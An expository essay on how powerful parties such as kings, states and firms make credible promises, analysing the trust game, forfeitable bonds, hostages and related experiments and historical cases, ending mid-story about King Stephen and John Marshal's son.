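# Self-binding commitments by powerful agents: bonds, hostages and tripwires

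## Why promises by a stronger party are hard to believe

A party binds itself when it voluntarily arranges to suffer a loss if it later breaks a promise, or makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible. Economists and political scientists study self-binding mostly in parties that nobody can easily punish, such as a king who borrows from his subjects, a great power that asks a small state to disarm and, more recently, companies that build powerful AI systems. Such a party often wants something that others will hand over only if they believe its promises. To be believed, it can post a bond (money it forfeits if it breaks its word), give a hostage, accept a tripwire (an arrangement under which a defined event sets off a damaging response) or limit itself by a constitution. Here, the stronger party is the side that could break an agreement and suffer little from anything the other side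 can do on its own.

### The trust game

Economists model this problem as a simple game. The weaker side moves first and either trusts the stronger side or refuses to deal. If it trusts, the stronger side then chooses whether to honour or abuse that trust.

| Outcome | Weaker side gets | Stronger side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker side refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Trust honoured | 5 | 5 |
| Trust abused | −10 | 12 |

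At the last move, a stronger side that already has the other's trust gets 12 by cheating and 5 by keeping the deal, so it cheats. The weaker side can predict this before it moves. It would lose 10 by trusting and get 0 by refusing, so it refuses. Both end with nothing, although both would have preferred the deal that pays 5 each. In a commitment problem like this one, a deal both sides want fails because both know that one side will later gain by breaking it.

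The freedom to cheat leaves the stronger side itself worse off. It never collects the 12, because nobody gives it the chance, and it loses the 5 it could have had. It should be willing to give up anything less than 5 to get rid of the option to cheat. James (2001), in *The Trust Paradox*, surveys the remedies economists have proposed for games of this kind, and nearly all of them change the second player's incentives. A penalty for abuse works only if it exceeds the extra gain from cheating, which is 7 in this case.

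James notes that players in laboratory versions of such dilemmas cooperate more often than the theory predicts. The weaker side also doesn't need to be certain of honest treatment before it trusts the stronger side. If it puts the chance of honest treatment at p, trusting has an expected value of 5p − 10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above two thirds. But the threshold rises with the damage the stronger side can do. If the possible loss is 100 instead of 10, the weaker side needs to be more than 95 percent sure.

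In laboratory experiments reported in *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas found that players reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when those ways were unevenly divided between them.

The assumption that the weaker side can refuse is questionable, because a strong ruler may simply take what it wants. The English Crown did so in the forced loan of 1604/5, which raised £111,891, nominally for one year. More than £20,000 was still owed in December 1609, according to *The paradox of power* (Mechanick, 2026), which draws on the economic historians North and Weingast. But people who expect confiscation stop investing, which leaves less to confiscate. The game applies to whatever the weaker side can still withhold, whether that is credit, investment or disarmament.

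### The right to be sued

Company law also shows how exposure to punishment can be an asset. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) points out that textbooks list two legal privileges of corporations, the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. He writes that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", since lenders and customers may avoid a firm they could not take to court. A firm needs this right to do business, even though it looks like a liability once a dispute starts.

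A government agency may also be unable to bind itself, even when it is willing to consider doing so. The CHIPS office, which awards United States subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing, wrote into its terms that it would administer grants at the government's discretion. Some applicants objected and wanted courts to hold the government to the "reasonableness" standard usual in commercial contracts. Mechanick, drawing on an account by people who worked there, reports that the office's lawyers concluded it had no authority to accept a stricter standard than general administrative law provides, under which a court can rule against the government only if it finds the government's action "arbitrary and capricious". The account is anecdotal and gives no count of lost projects.

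### Why the usual supports weaken

Most promises between equals rest on courts, retaliation or reputation. Each of them gets weaker as the gap in power grows.

A sovereign usually controls the courts, so they can't be relied on to enforce its promises. In 1625 the jurist Hugo Grotius reported that almost all jurists thought a king's contracts with his subjects unenforceable by human law, as the political scientist Gary Cox recounts in *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*. Machiavelli had already advised wise rulers to break their word when keeping it would hurt them. If a ruler can make and unmake promises by decree, only retaliation can enforce them. Cox therefore considers such a ruler's promise credible only if the ruler would lose less by keeping it than the people holding the promise could make the ruler lose by retaliating. In the trust game, the stronger side gives up 7 by keeping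 the promise. A neighbour of roughly equal strength can probably do that much damage in return. A much weaker one cannot, and the gain from cheating it is not correspondingly smaller.

Reputation looks more promising because it needs no force, only the prospect of further business. Suppose the two sides play the game repeatedly, and a single abuse ends their dealings for good. Let d be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Honesty is then worth 5/(1 − d) in total and cheating is worth 12 once, so honesty pays if d is at least 7/12, or about 58 percent, which is not a demanding figure. But a stronger party can often seize more at once than an equal could, and if the prize for cheating is 50 instead of 12, d has to reach 90 percent. Reputation also works only if the cheat values the injured parties' future business. A medieval ruler who robbed one foreign merchant lost only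 that merchant's trade. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, interpret the merchant guilds of the late Middle Ages as a remedy for this, because a guild organised the merchants to act together and so made the loss large enough for rulers to commit themselves to the safety of foreign traders. This interpretation fits historical evidence to a game-theoretic model, and an older view holds that the guilds were monopolies.

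Promises are even harder to believe when relative strength is changing. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* analyses rivals who can agree on how to divide things today but cannot commit to future divisions. If one side is gaining strength fast enough, the other may prefer a damaging fight now to a bargain that the rising side will rewrite later. The rising side's good conduct today is also poor evidence that it will keep its promises, since it may behave well only because of constraints it still faces.

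Power can shift from one party to another in an afternoon. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and wants to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him. But both men know that the prisoner will become the stronger party as soon as he is free, and they may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding.

### Threats to fight and promises of restraint

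Strength makes a party's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. A stronger party expects to lose less by fighting, which makes its threat to fight more believable if the other side refuses a demand. But this also makes it more tempting for the stronger party to return with another demand after the other side has complied. Promises are also harder to believe because a successful threat never has to be carried out, whereas a successful promise requires its maker to give something up afterward.

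Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), measured separately how power affects the credibility of threats and of assurances. In March 2018 they gave 1,028 Americans a fictional crisis set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the disputed Diaoyu (or Senkaku) Islands. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Chinese superiority raised the credibility of China's threat by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale and lowered the credibility of its assurance, that compliance would bring peace, by about 0.18. The researchers also varied whether China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam. When it had, respondents rated its assurances about 0.34 points more credible, with no measurable loss in the credibility of its threats.

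On balance, a stronger China still got more compliance, because its threat gained more credibility than its assurance lost. This counts against the claim that power defeats itself, although the respondents were members of the public reacting to a story, and leaders might weigh things differently. In coercion, the threat can make up for a doubtful assurance, but someone deciding whether to lend or invest faces no threat that would push them into the deal, so nothing offsets the stronger party's loss of credibility.

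Stronger states that use coercion get what they demand only 36 percent of the time, according to a figure Reid Pauly cites in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to *The Art of Coercion* (2025). He attributes this to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps a state takes to make its threat credible undermine its promise not to punish a target that gives in. The success rate alone cannot establish this, because the targets easiest to frighten may give in before anyone threatens them. His case studies provide more of the support. In the talks that ended Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Qaddafi repeatedly suspected that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway. Pauly finds that the invasion of Iraq and the capture of Saddam Hussein made Qaddafi ask for more assurance. Washington and London eventually gave him enough to close the deal, but eight years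 later their aircraft helped to topple him.

### Hobbes's objection

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a stronger party cannot bind itself, even if it wants to. In "Of Civil Laws", chapter 26 of *Leviathan*, he denies that a sovereign is subject to the laws it makes, because it can repeal any law that troubles it, and anyone who can be free whenever he likes is already free. He concludes that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", since whoever can bind can also release.

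Hobbes also argues that a sovereign cannot solve this problem by giving someone else the power of release. If anyone else had the right to dissolve a supposedly sovereign parliament, he writes, that person would also have the right to control it, and would be the real sovereign. By the same reasoning, if someone else can hold a party to its promise, that party is not the stronger one, and if no one can, it can release itself and the promise is empty. A ruler also does not always need to repeal an inconvenient law, because Hobbes holds that only the sovereign may appoint the law's interpreters, and they can read it in the ruler's favour.

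The argument is strongest as a claim about legal authority. It does not show that a party can release itself without consequences, since a king may have every right to repudiate his debts and still find that nobody will lend to him during the next war. It also does not cover acts that no decree can reverse, such as burning a bridge. And the word "only" excludes promises as Schelling describes them, which are commitments to the other party in the bargain, who decides whether to waive them. These objections weaken as the party grows stronger, because one with enough power can do without lenders, rebuild the bridge and bully the other side into a waiver.

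### Three ways to bind oneself

A party that wants to escape Hobbes's conclusion can work on different parts of the trust game.

The stronger party can change the payoffs so that abuse brings less than 5 or honesty brings more than 12. It can still cheat, but it would do better by being honest. Publicly pledging its reputation changes the payoffs in this way, and so does posting a bond. This approach accepts Hobbes's point that the party can release itself from its promise, and relies on the changed payoffs to keep it honest.

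A stronger party can make a promise believable by removing its own means of breaking it, so that a later change of mind makes no difference. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault, which the manager cannot open early even at gunpoint, and two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and may have to ruin the island to make sure neither does. Competing firms that promise to stay out of each other's markets might redesign their products so that they would not sell there.

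The stronger party can also give the decision to someone with different incentives. Schelling describes an agent whose salary or business reputation depends on carrying out a commitment and who bears none of the further losses. His examples mostly concern threats, but the method also applies to promises, because the party that would gain the 12 no longer decides whether to abuse the weaker side's trust. Hobbes's fork is most serious here, since a principal who can dismiss the agent has given up very little control.

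### Four questions to ask of any device

Real arrangements mix these methods, and an impressive ceremony can hide a weak one. Four questions help to tell them apart.

A stronger party's promise is believable only if breaking it would make that party lose something it values more than what it would gain by cheating. A sum that would ruin the weaker party may be trivial to the stronger one.

A stake does little to make a promise more believable if the promise-maker keeps it. The weaker side can hold the stake if it can stop the stronger party from taking it back. An outside party such as a court or a bank can also hold it, as can the supporters on whom a ruler's power depends.

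The event that triggers the loss has to be something others can observe. In 1950 the agency that ran Marshall Plan aid announced that it would reward countries with sound policies by giving them larger allotments. It had not fixed the baseline allotments, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country's allotment had been raised or cut, and Schelling says the plan was implausible. Workable triggers are often crude for this reason. An employer who cannot watch for theft may have to treat a set amount of missing stock as proof of it.

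A stronger party's promise is hard to believe if that party can later undo it. The most obvious way is to cancel it outright. Cox lists two others that leave the original promise formally intact: transferring it to another party, and eroding its value by issuing more of the same. James I of England sold baronetcies at £1,095 each and pledged to create only a fixed number. He later sold more, and the price fell to £220. Private contracts have a similar weakness. A house buyer might bet a third party a large sum that he will not pay more than $16,000, and so make $16,000 his final offer. The seller can then negotiate with the third party to release the buyer from the bet.

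Schelling's example of the kidnapper and his prisoner does fairly well on these tests. Schelling suggests that the prisoner commit a disgraceful act in front of his captor, or confess to an old one, so that the captor can expose him if he talks. The stake is the prisoner's reputation or liberty, and the kidnapper holds it. The trigger is an arrest based on the prisoner's evidence, which the kidnapper will certainly notice. The arrangement is weakest on the last test, because the prisoner can go to the police and confess to the act first.

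## Bonds: how a forfeitable stake changes incentives

In the trust game, cheating pays the stronger side 12 instead of 5, so a bond has to offset an advantage of 7. Suppose the stronger side deposits 8 with a third party before the weaker side decides, and will certainly lose the deposit if it cheats. Cheating now pays 12 − 8 = 4, while honesty still pays 5 because the deposit is returned. The weaker side can work this out, so it trusts the stronger side and both collect 5.

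The sociologist Raub (2009) gives the general version in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, using "hostage" for any stake that a party gives up voluntarily, including money. If a bond is worth more to its owner than the owner would gain by cheating, the owner can rationally post it voluntarily and the other side can rationally rely on it. Only the bond's value to its owner matters, so it can deter cheating even if nobody else wants it.

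### How large the bond must be

The simple version assumes that a cheat always loses the bond. Let B be the size of the bond and p the chance that a breach leads to forfeiture. Let r be the chance that the stronger side then takes the bond back, for instance by seizing it or by bullying whoever holds it. A cheat expects to lose p(1 − r)B, so the promise holds if

p(1 − r)B ≥ 7.

With a bond of 10 and p = 0.8, the stronger side expects to lose 8 by cheating if it has no chance of recovering the bond (r = 0), so it keeps its word. If it has a one in four chance of recovering the bond, the expected loss drops to 6 and it cheats. Deterring it would then take a bond of about 11.7. At r = 0.9 the bond would have to be 87.5, and at r = 1 no bond is large enough. A party that can take its bond back at will is like Hobbes's sovereign, who can release himself from any obligation.

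Power affects both probabilities. A stronger party may be able to hide a breach or intimidate whoever must declare it, which lowers p. It may also control the territory where the bond is held, which raises r. The same sum is therefore a weaker guarantee from a great power than from a shopkeeper, and weaker still because the great power would miss the money less.

### When an honest party can lose its bond

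In the simple model, a bigger bond is always better, since an honest party gets it back whatever its size. Raub regards this as a flaw, because it implies that people would happily stake something extremely valuable on a minor promise, which they don't do in practice. For example, employment contracts that make staff repay training costs if they leave early usually cover only part of those costs.

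The explanation is that honest parties sometimes lose their bonds too. In Raub's example, an employer invests in a new member of staff who then falls ill. An inspector might also misread a measurement, or a dishonest partner might invent a breach. Let q be the chance that the stronger side loses its bond for good although it kept its promise. Honesty is now worth 5 − qB and cheating is worth 12 − p(1 − r)B, so the promise holds if

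(p(1 − r) − q)B ≥ 7.

The stronger side must also be willing to post the bond. It gets nothing without a deal, so it will post only if 5 − qB is at least zero, which means qB can be at most 5. This sets a maximum size for the bond, in addition to the minimum set by the first condition.

| p | r | q | Smallest bond that keeps the promise | Largest bond the stronger side would post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
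| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 8.75 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0 | 11.7 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 14 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.35 | 15.6 | 14.3 |

In the last row the minimum is above the maximum, so no bond works. Together, the two conditions imply that a workable bond exists only if an honest party's risk of losing it, q, is at most 5/12 of a cheat's, p(1 − r).

That ratio gets stricter as the prize for cheating grows. If the stronger side could seize 50 instead of 12, q could be at most a tenth of p(1 − r). With p = 0.8 and r = 0, q, the chance of a wrongful loss, can be as high as 33% in the original game but only 8% with the larger prize. A party with more to gain by cheating therefore needs a more accurate judge as well as a larger bond. This is a problem for promises about secret weapons programmes or the internal conduct of a company, where the gains may be large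 and the evidence poor.

Raub's fuller model likewise puts an upper limit on the bond only where honest parties can lose it, and that limit depends on how much the deal is worth to the party posting the bond. He also allows for the costs of posting, such as legal fees, the lost use of the money and reduced freedom to adapt. These costs reduce the 5 that makes the deal worthwhile without deterring a breach, because an honest party and a cheat both bear them.

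### Binding, compensation and signalling

A bond can bind the party that posts it, compensate the other side after a breach, and signal something about the poster that the other side can't observe. Raub (2004), in *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust*, combines these three effects in one model. Raub and Buskens (2006), in *Spieltheoretische Modellierungen und empirische Anwendungen in der Soziologie*, illustrate them with a used-car dealer who offers a warranty. The dealer has less reason to sell a bad car, because he will have to repair it at his own expense. A buyer who gets a bad car anyway doesn't pay for the repairs. The buyer may also infer from the warranty that this dealer has few bad cars to sell.

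Compensation matters most when the weaker side is unsure what the stronger side will do. Without a bond, the weaker side in the trust game must be two-thirds sure of honest treatment before it trusts. Suppose the weaker side has an 80 percent chance of receiving a forfeited bond of 10 after a breach. Its expected loss from abuse falls from 10 to 2, and it needs to be only about 29 percent sure. A bond of 12.5 on the same terms would cover the expected loss. Trusting would then carry no expected loss, even if the weaker side had badly underestimated the stronger side's temptation.

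The same stake can be worth different amounts to the two sides. In one of Raub's examples, a professional who takes a new job buys a house nearby. Leaving the job early would mean moving again, so the house binds the employee, but it is worth nothing to the employer if the employee leaves. A promise to repay training costs both binds the employee and compensates the employer. Raub's model requires compensation only where there is a substantial risk that things will go wrong despite honest behaviour. If the risk is small, the bond only needs to bind or signal. Some losses cannot be compensated with money, such as when a small state gives up its weapons in return for a promise and then loses its independence.

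In Raub's model, posting a bond can signal that a party is reliable only if reliable parties lose less by posting it than unreliable ones do. Raub gives the example of an employer who cannot tell whether a new employee expects offers from elsewhere. Buying a house near the job weakens the employee's bargaining position with a rival employer, which matters only if he expects to bargain with one. If he buys the house, the employer can infer that he probably has no such plans.

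An ordinary refundable deposit often doesn't show whether the party posting it is reliable. If the deposit is large enough to bind, an unreliable party may also post it and then behave well to get it back. The weaker side doesn't need to know the stronger party's character while the bond is in place, but good behaviour during that time is poor evidence of how the stronger party will behave after the bond is returned.

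### Who should receive a forfeited bond

In the simple model, a forfeited bond deters cheating equally well whether it goes to the victim, goes to someone else or is destroyed, because the cheat loses it in each case, but where it goes does change everyone else's incentives.

Paying a forfeited bond to the victim compensates it, but also gives the weaker side a motive to allege a breach that never happened. In the trust game, the weaker side earns 5 from an honest deal, or 15 if it can also obtain a bond of 10 through a false accusation. This motive raises q, and a stronger side that sees the danger may refuse to post a bond.

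Destroying the bond removes that motive, but makes it easier for a cheat to buy its way out. If the bond is lost only when the victim reports the breach, a victim who gets nothing from the forfeiture has little reason to insist on it, so the cheat can offer 2 for silence and keep a bond of 10. A victim entitled to the 10 would hold out for roughly that much. The bet made by Schelling's house buyer has the same weakness, because the seller can negotiate it away.

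Paying the bond to a third party avoids enriching the accuser, but if the third party also decides whether a breach took place, it has a motive to find one. Dutch house sales handle this by having a notary hold the money without any claim to it. Raub and Buskens describe how the buyer deposits 10 percent of the price with the notary on signing the contract, typically some months before the property changes hands. If the buyer backs out, the seller gets the deposit. The seller also agrees in the contract to give up 10 percent of the price if he backs out. The buyer has already handed over his stake, whereas the seller has only promised to pay. That difference matters little between householders who can sue each other, but it would matter a great deal if one of them controlled the courts.

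### Laboratory tests

In Raub and Keren's *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (1993), the number of people who put up the same sum of money varied widely with the rules for losing it. Raub and Buskens describe one of the experiments, in which 73 students at Utrecht University played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players are tempted to cheat. Each player got 8 guilders if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 2. The students believed they were playing one another, but the researchers had programmed the partner's moves in advance.

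After one ordinary round, in which the partner defected, the students could give the experimenter a pledge of 4 guilders before playing again. The pledge was twice the 2 guilders a player could gain by defecting, so it was large enough to bind in all three versions of the game.

In one version, players got their pledge back only if they cooperated, and the experimenter kept any forfeited money. Only 4 of 23 students made the pledge. Declining made sense, because if only one player pledged, the other would defect, and the player who had pledged could either cooperate and get 2 or defect and lose the pledge.

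In another version, the researchers removed this trap by returning the pledge if both players defected, and 11 of 22 students posted it. Pledging was now part of a rational plan but still risky, because a student who cooperated would get only 2 guilders if the partner pledged and then defected.

The remaining version returned the pledge whenever the other player had not made one. If both had pledged, a defector's 4 guilders went to the other player. A cooperator facing a defector would then get 2 + 4 = 6 guilders, more than the 4 that each player would get without pledges. In this version, 25 of 28 students posted the pledge.

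The rise from 17 to 50 to 89 percent suggests that people look closely at how they might lose a bond before they post it. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of compensation on the last increase, because the rules for getting the pledge back changed at the same time. Raub cites better evidence that compensation has a strong effect on trust and cooperation, from a wider set of experiments that includes work by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens on trust games.

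Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, study a situation closer to that of a stronger party, because only one player in their experiment could cheat. They recruited 288 people, mostly students in London and Exeter. An investor could keep 2 points or give them to an "allocator", which quadrupled them to 8. The allocator then either split the 8 points equally or kept them all. Keeping everything earned the allocator 4 points more than sharing, so sharing was the better choice only if the allocator stood to lose a stake of more than 4 points.

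After five rounds of the plain game, most groups played ten rounds in which the allocator first placed a stake in escrow. The computer destroyed the stake of any allocator who kept everything. The largest possible stake was 3 points in some sessions, which is too little to remove the incentive to keep everything, and 6 in others. Allocators chose the stake in some sessions, and the computer imposed it in the rest.

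| Stake | How it was set | Investors who invested | Allocators who then shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None possible | – | 40% | 41% |
| 3, the largest possible | chosen | 59% | 39% |
| 3, the largest possible | imposed | 59% | 43% |
| 3, when 6 was possible | chosen | 23% | 3 of 8 |
| 3, when 6 was possible | imposed | 32% | 35% |
| 6 | chosen | 92% | 97% |
| 6 | imposed | 100% | 95% |

Allocators who could stake 6 points did so 76 percent of the time, and nearly all of them then shared. The stake worked about equally well when the computer imposed it, so in this experiment it seems to have worked by binding the allocators rather than by revealing which were trustworthy.

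The 3-point stake shows that a bond can look serious but be too small to change behaviour. When it was the largest stake available, more investors invested than in the game without stakes, but allocators shared no more often. Investors who trusted a voluntary stake of 3 got back an average of about 1.6 points for the 2 they had put in. Where allocators chose between staking 3 and staking nothing, the rate of sharing fell from about half in the first of the ten rounds to zero in the last. The investors gradually learned to trust less because they played repeatedly for small sums, but a state or company that relies on a single large promise may not get another chance.

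In both laboratories, a neutral outsider held the stake and no cheat could escape the penalty. In the earlier notation, p was 1 and r was 0, and the escrow experiment also had no wrongful losses. The results are therefore good evidence that people respond sensibly to the size and terms of a bond when they are sure someone will enforce it. None of the players had any power over the experimenter or the computer, and a stronger party would differ from a student most in having power over the enforcer.

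### Deposits without a strong authority

Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose a deposit scheme that could work for countries that sign a climate treaty, which have no computer to confiscate their stakes and need to rely on a much weaker enforcer. Every country first pays a deposit to a neutral fund. If all of them pay, each gets its deposit back once it has made its agreed contribution. If even one refuses, the fund returns all the deposits and the countries carry on as if there had been no scheme, so no country takes a risk by depositing first.

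The proposal is theoretical. Suppose five countries are each supposed to spend 10 on cutting pollution, and every unit spent is worth 0.4 to each of the five. A country that spends its 10 gets only 4 back from its own effort, so it saves 6 by doing nothing. If all five contribute, each receives benefits of 20 at a cost of 10. If each country must put down a deposit of slightly more than 6 and loses it by not contributing, then contributing is the better choice for every country, whatever the others do.

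Because the countries pay in advance, nobody has to collect a fine from an unwilling government. Gerber and Wichardt point out that the fund only has to resist demands to repay forfeited deposits, and can leave each country to prove that it has contributed. They suggest the World Bank as a possible holder. This seems reasonable for a group of roughly equal states, but demands from a much stronger state are difficult to resist. The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder, so a deposit there would probably bind a small member more firmly than it would bind the United States.

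Large promises also need large deposits. In the example, each country must have at least 16, with 10 for the contribution and 6 for the deposit. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting the work into stages, with the fund returning each deposit in time to secure the next stage. With ten stages, each deposit would be only about 0.6. A stronger party with limited funds could use the same method, but only if the gain from cheating also comes in small pieces, which it doesn't if the other side's first concession lets the stronger party seize everything at once.

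Cherry and McEvoy tested a deposit scheme of this kind in the laboratory (*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, 2013). Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, which they got back if they kept their commitments. Groups came close to the best possible joint result when the agreement required everyone to join. The scheme did much less well, and sometimes did harm, when an agreement could go ahead with only some of the group, because a player who stays out can then enjoy what the members provide without risking any money.

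Who pays for enforcement also matters. In an earlier experiment by McEvoy and colleagues (2008), coalition members could break their commitments and had to pay for the enforcement meant to stop them. Overall contributions fell, partly because a stable coalition needed more members and partly because many members broke their commitments anyway. Contributions rose significantly when the researchers required everyone to join.

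A later experiment seems to contradict the escrow results. In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that deposits helped groups cooperate even when the deposits were too small to deter cheating, and even when players were unsure how much they would gain from cooperating. They conclude that the deposits helped people coordinate. A player who sees everyone else put money down has more reason to expect them to contribute, and may be more willing to contribute too.

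This probably doesn't carry over to a single stronger party. Members of a group often hold back because they fear that the others will. The allocator in the escrow game had no such fear, since the investor had already handed over the money by the time the allocator chose. The only obstacle was the temptation to keep the money, and a stake of 3 points was not enough to overcome it. Bracht and Feltovich's experiment is therefore the better guide to promises that only one side can break.

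### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

American coal mining shows the risk of letting the promise-maker keep the stake. Mining companies in the United States must provide a bond to cover the cost of cleaning up the land they dig if they fail to do it themselves. For some large companies, regulators accepted "self-bonds", which were the companies' own guarantees to pay, instead of collateral. Several of these companies, including Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

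A self-bond adds almost nothing to a company's incentives. A solvent mining company already has a legal duty to clean up, and the authorities can sue it if it refuses. Under its guarantee, it risks only having to pay what it already owed. The guarantee would be useful if the company ran out of money, but by then the company may have nothing left to pay with. In terms of the bond inequality, the regulator had relied on a large B without noticing that r would be close to 1 when the bond was needed.

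Suppose a company guarantees a clean-up that will cost $100 million, then fails with enough assets to pay its ordinary creditors 15 cents on the dollar. If the guarantee ranks equally with those other debts, the regulator receives $15 million. A $100 million deposit in an outside account that other creditors couldn't claim would have covered the whole cost. But the company would have had to tie up that money for years or pay an insurer to back the guarantee, and self-bonds are attractive because they avoid this expense.

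Accepting guarantees only from large, healthy companies gives limited protection. A mine may operate for decades, so a company can be financially strong when it opens the mine and weak when the clean-up falls due. Coal producers also depend on the same market, so a drop in demand can get several of them into trouble together. Even if a regulator has spread the risk over many companies, most of the guarantees may lose their value at once.

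People may also be too ready to accept such guarantees. Bracht and Feltovich describe an experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which allocators could offer investors a "satisfaction guaranteed" option that would cancel an unsatisfactory deal. In one version, allocators could ignore the guarantee afterwards. Investment was still high when they offered it, though lower than with a binding guarantee. The allocators also returned much of the money, so the investors were not foolish to trust them. But the allocators had the money to keep their promise, whereas a bankrupt company cannot pay for a clean-up even if its managers are honest.

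When a self-bonded company starts to weaken financially, the regulator can demand real collateral, but a company short of cash may not be able to provide it, and the demand could push it into bankruptcy. If the regulator waits, the company may recover, or it may fail later with fewer assets left to claim. The company can use this to its advantage, because both sides know that enforcing the rule might cause the loss the regulator wants to avoid. A regulator who had required outside collateral before mining began would not face this choice.

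## Hostages: people and assets held by the other side

When the coal companies failed, the regulators held no collateral themselves. A hostage avoids this problem because the party relying on the promise holds the collateral. If a king gives his son to a rival and then breaks their treaty, the rival can punish the king without a court, a notary or a neutral fund.

A hostage can also be worth far more to the giver than to the holder. Parisi (2017) uses this difference to distinguish hostages from collateral, which both sides usually value equally. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* shows why the difference matters, using the example of a merchant who orders rice for delivery in a month. The seller fears that the merchant will refuse the delivery, so he asks for a cash deposit. But the deposit gives the seller a reason to break the contract himself, keep the money and sell the rice to someone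 else. If the merchant leaves his eldest son with the seller instead, the seller gains nothing by keeping the boy, and the merchant still has a strong reason to pay.

### Williamson's model

Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) applied the idea of hostages to ordinary business contracts, and his *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) reworked the model. In the model, a buyer orders a part from a supplier, which can make it with general-purpose machines or buy special tooling that makes it more cheaply but has no other use. The buyer learns only later how much the part is worth to it, and may then cancel. Once the supplier has paid for the tooling, the buyer is like the stronger side in the trust game, because it can cancel and leave the supplier with the loss.

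Suppose the tooling costs $10 and making the part costs another $20. The part is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the buyer. Once the supplier has bought the tooling, the part is worth making whenever the buyer turns out to value it at more than $20.

If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to recover the $10 from the orders that go through. It breaks even at a price of about $35.50, because the buyer takes delivery 64.5 percent of the time and the supplier earns $15.50 above its production cost on each delivery. But the buyer now cancels whenever the part is worth less than $35.50, even if it is worth more than the $20 it would cost to make.

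Now suppose the buyer hands over something worth $10, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The supplier recovers its tooling cost either way, so it can charge $30. Cancelling costs the buyer $10, so it takes delivery whenever the part is worth more than $20. The buyer is better off, even though it gave the hostage.

In general, let m be the chance that the buyer cancels, h the hostage's value to the buyer and a the share of that value that the supplier gets. The supplier's break-even price is

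20 + (10 − m·a·h)/(1 − m).

| Arrangement | Price | Buyer cancels if the part is worth less than | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostage | $35.50 | $35.50 | $20.80 |
| $10 hostage, worth $10 to the supplier | $30 | $20 | $22.00 |
| $10 hostage, worth nothing to the supplier | $33 | $23 | $19.70 |

On the assumptions in this example, money is the best hostage. A hostage that the supplier doesn't want leaves the buyer worse off than no hostage at all. Each cancellation costs the buyer $10 without compensating the supplier, which still has to recover its losses through the price.

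Williamson has reservations about using money as a hostage, because the supplier may be dishonest too. It could withhold information or do the bare minimum the contract requires, so that the buyer cancels and forfeits the money. It could also claim to have spent $10 on tooling when it had spent much less. In some industries, it could use the tooling to enter the buyer's own market after taking the hostage.

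Williamson's best-known advice is that a king who must give one of two equally loved daughters as a hostage should give the "ugly" one, because the holder is less likely to look for an excuse to keep her. Williamson limits this advice to cases where the hostage only has to screen out unreliable partners and the holder doesn't need compensation. An unwanted hostage also makes sense if the holder is likely to cheat, or if no payment could make up for a breach, as when a small state's independence is at stake.

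### What happened to medieval hostages

A hostage that the holder has no use for creates a different difficulty, since the holder also gains little by harming it after a breach. Medieval Europeans used hostages to guarantee treaties, military commitments and debts, and the threat to the hostages' lives was supposed to deter breaches. *Hostages in the Middle Ages* (Kosto, 2012) found that people often broke these agreements, but that holders rarely executed the hostages. According to the history blogger Beach Combing (2012), in *Hostage Taking in Ancient and Medieval Times*, Kosto found only about thirty killings.

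Hostage-holders sometimes carried out the threat. Diarmait, king of Leinster in Ireland, gave his son to Ruaidrí of Connacht as a hostage and then rebelled. Ruaidrí warned him the first time, but after a second rebellion sent him the boy's head. Cnut, the future king of England, disfigured hostages whom the English had given to his father (Bennett and Weikert 2016, *The State of Play*).

Holders had several reasons not to kill their hostages. Killing one ended the leverage he gave them over the giver's future actions, and a living hostage could be useful in other ways, particularly if he was likely to inherit power. Rome held Demetrius, a son of the king of Macedon, for six years in the 190s BC. It then released him early to reward his father for help in a war, and gained a friend at the Macedonian court. Almost all the early releases that ancient authors explain were favours of this kind,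 according to *The Termination of Hostageship*.

Hostages could still have worked as guarantees. By the bond inequality, a father who values his son at 100 will be deterred from cheating for a gain of 7 by a 10 percent chance that the holder will kill the boy after a breach, but not by a 5 percent chance.

Thirty killings don't show which of these chances is more realistic. To estimate the risk, a historian would need to know how many givers broke their word while the holder still held a hostage. Successful agreements also left fewer records. *The Termination of Hostageship* finds no explicit ancient example of a holder returning hostages simply because the giver had kept the agreement, presumably because such returns were too ordinary to mention.

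### King Stephen and John Marshal's son

In 1152, during a civil war over the English crown, King Stephen besieged Newbury Castle, which a minor baron named John Marshal was defending for Stephen's rival Matilda. As Friedman tells the story, John offered to surrender if no relieving army arrived within three days, and gave the king his second son, William, as a guarantee. John used the pause to bring in supplies and soldiers. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons.

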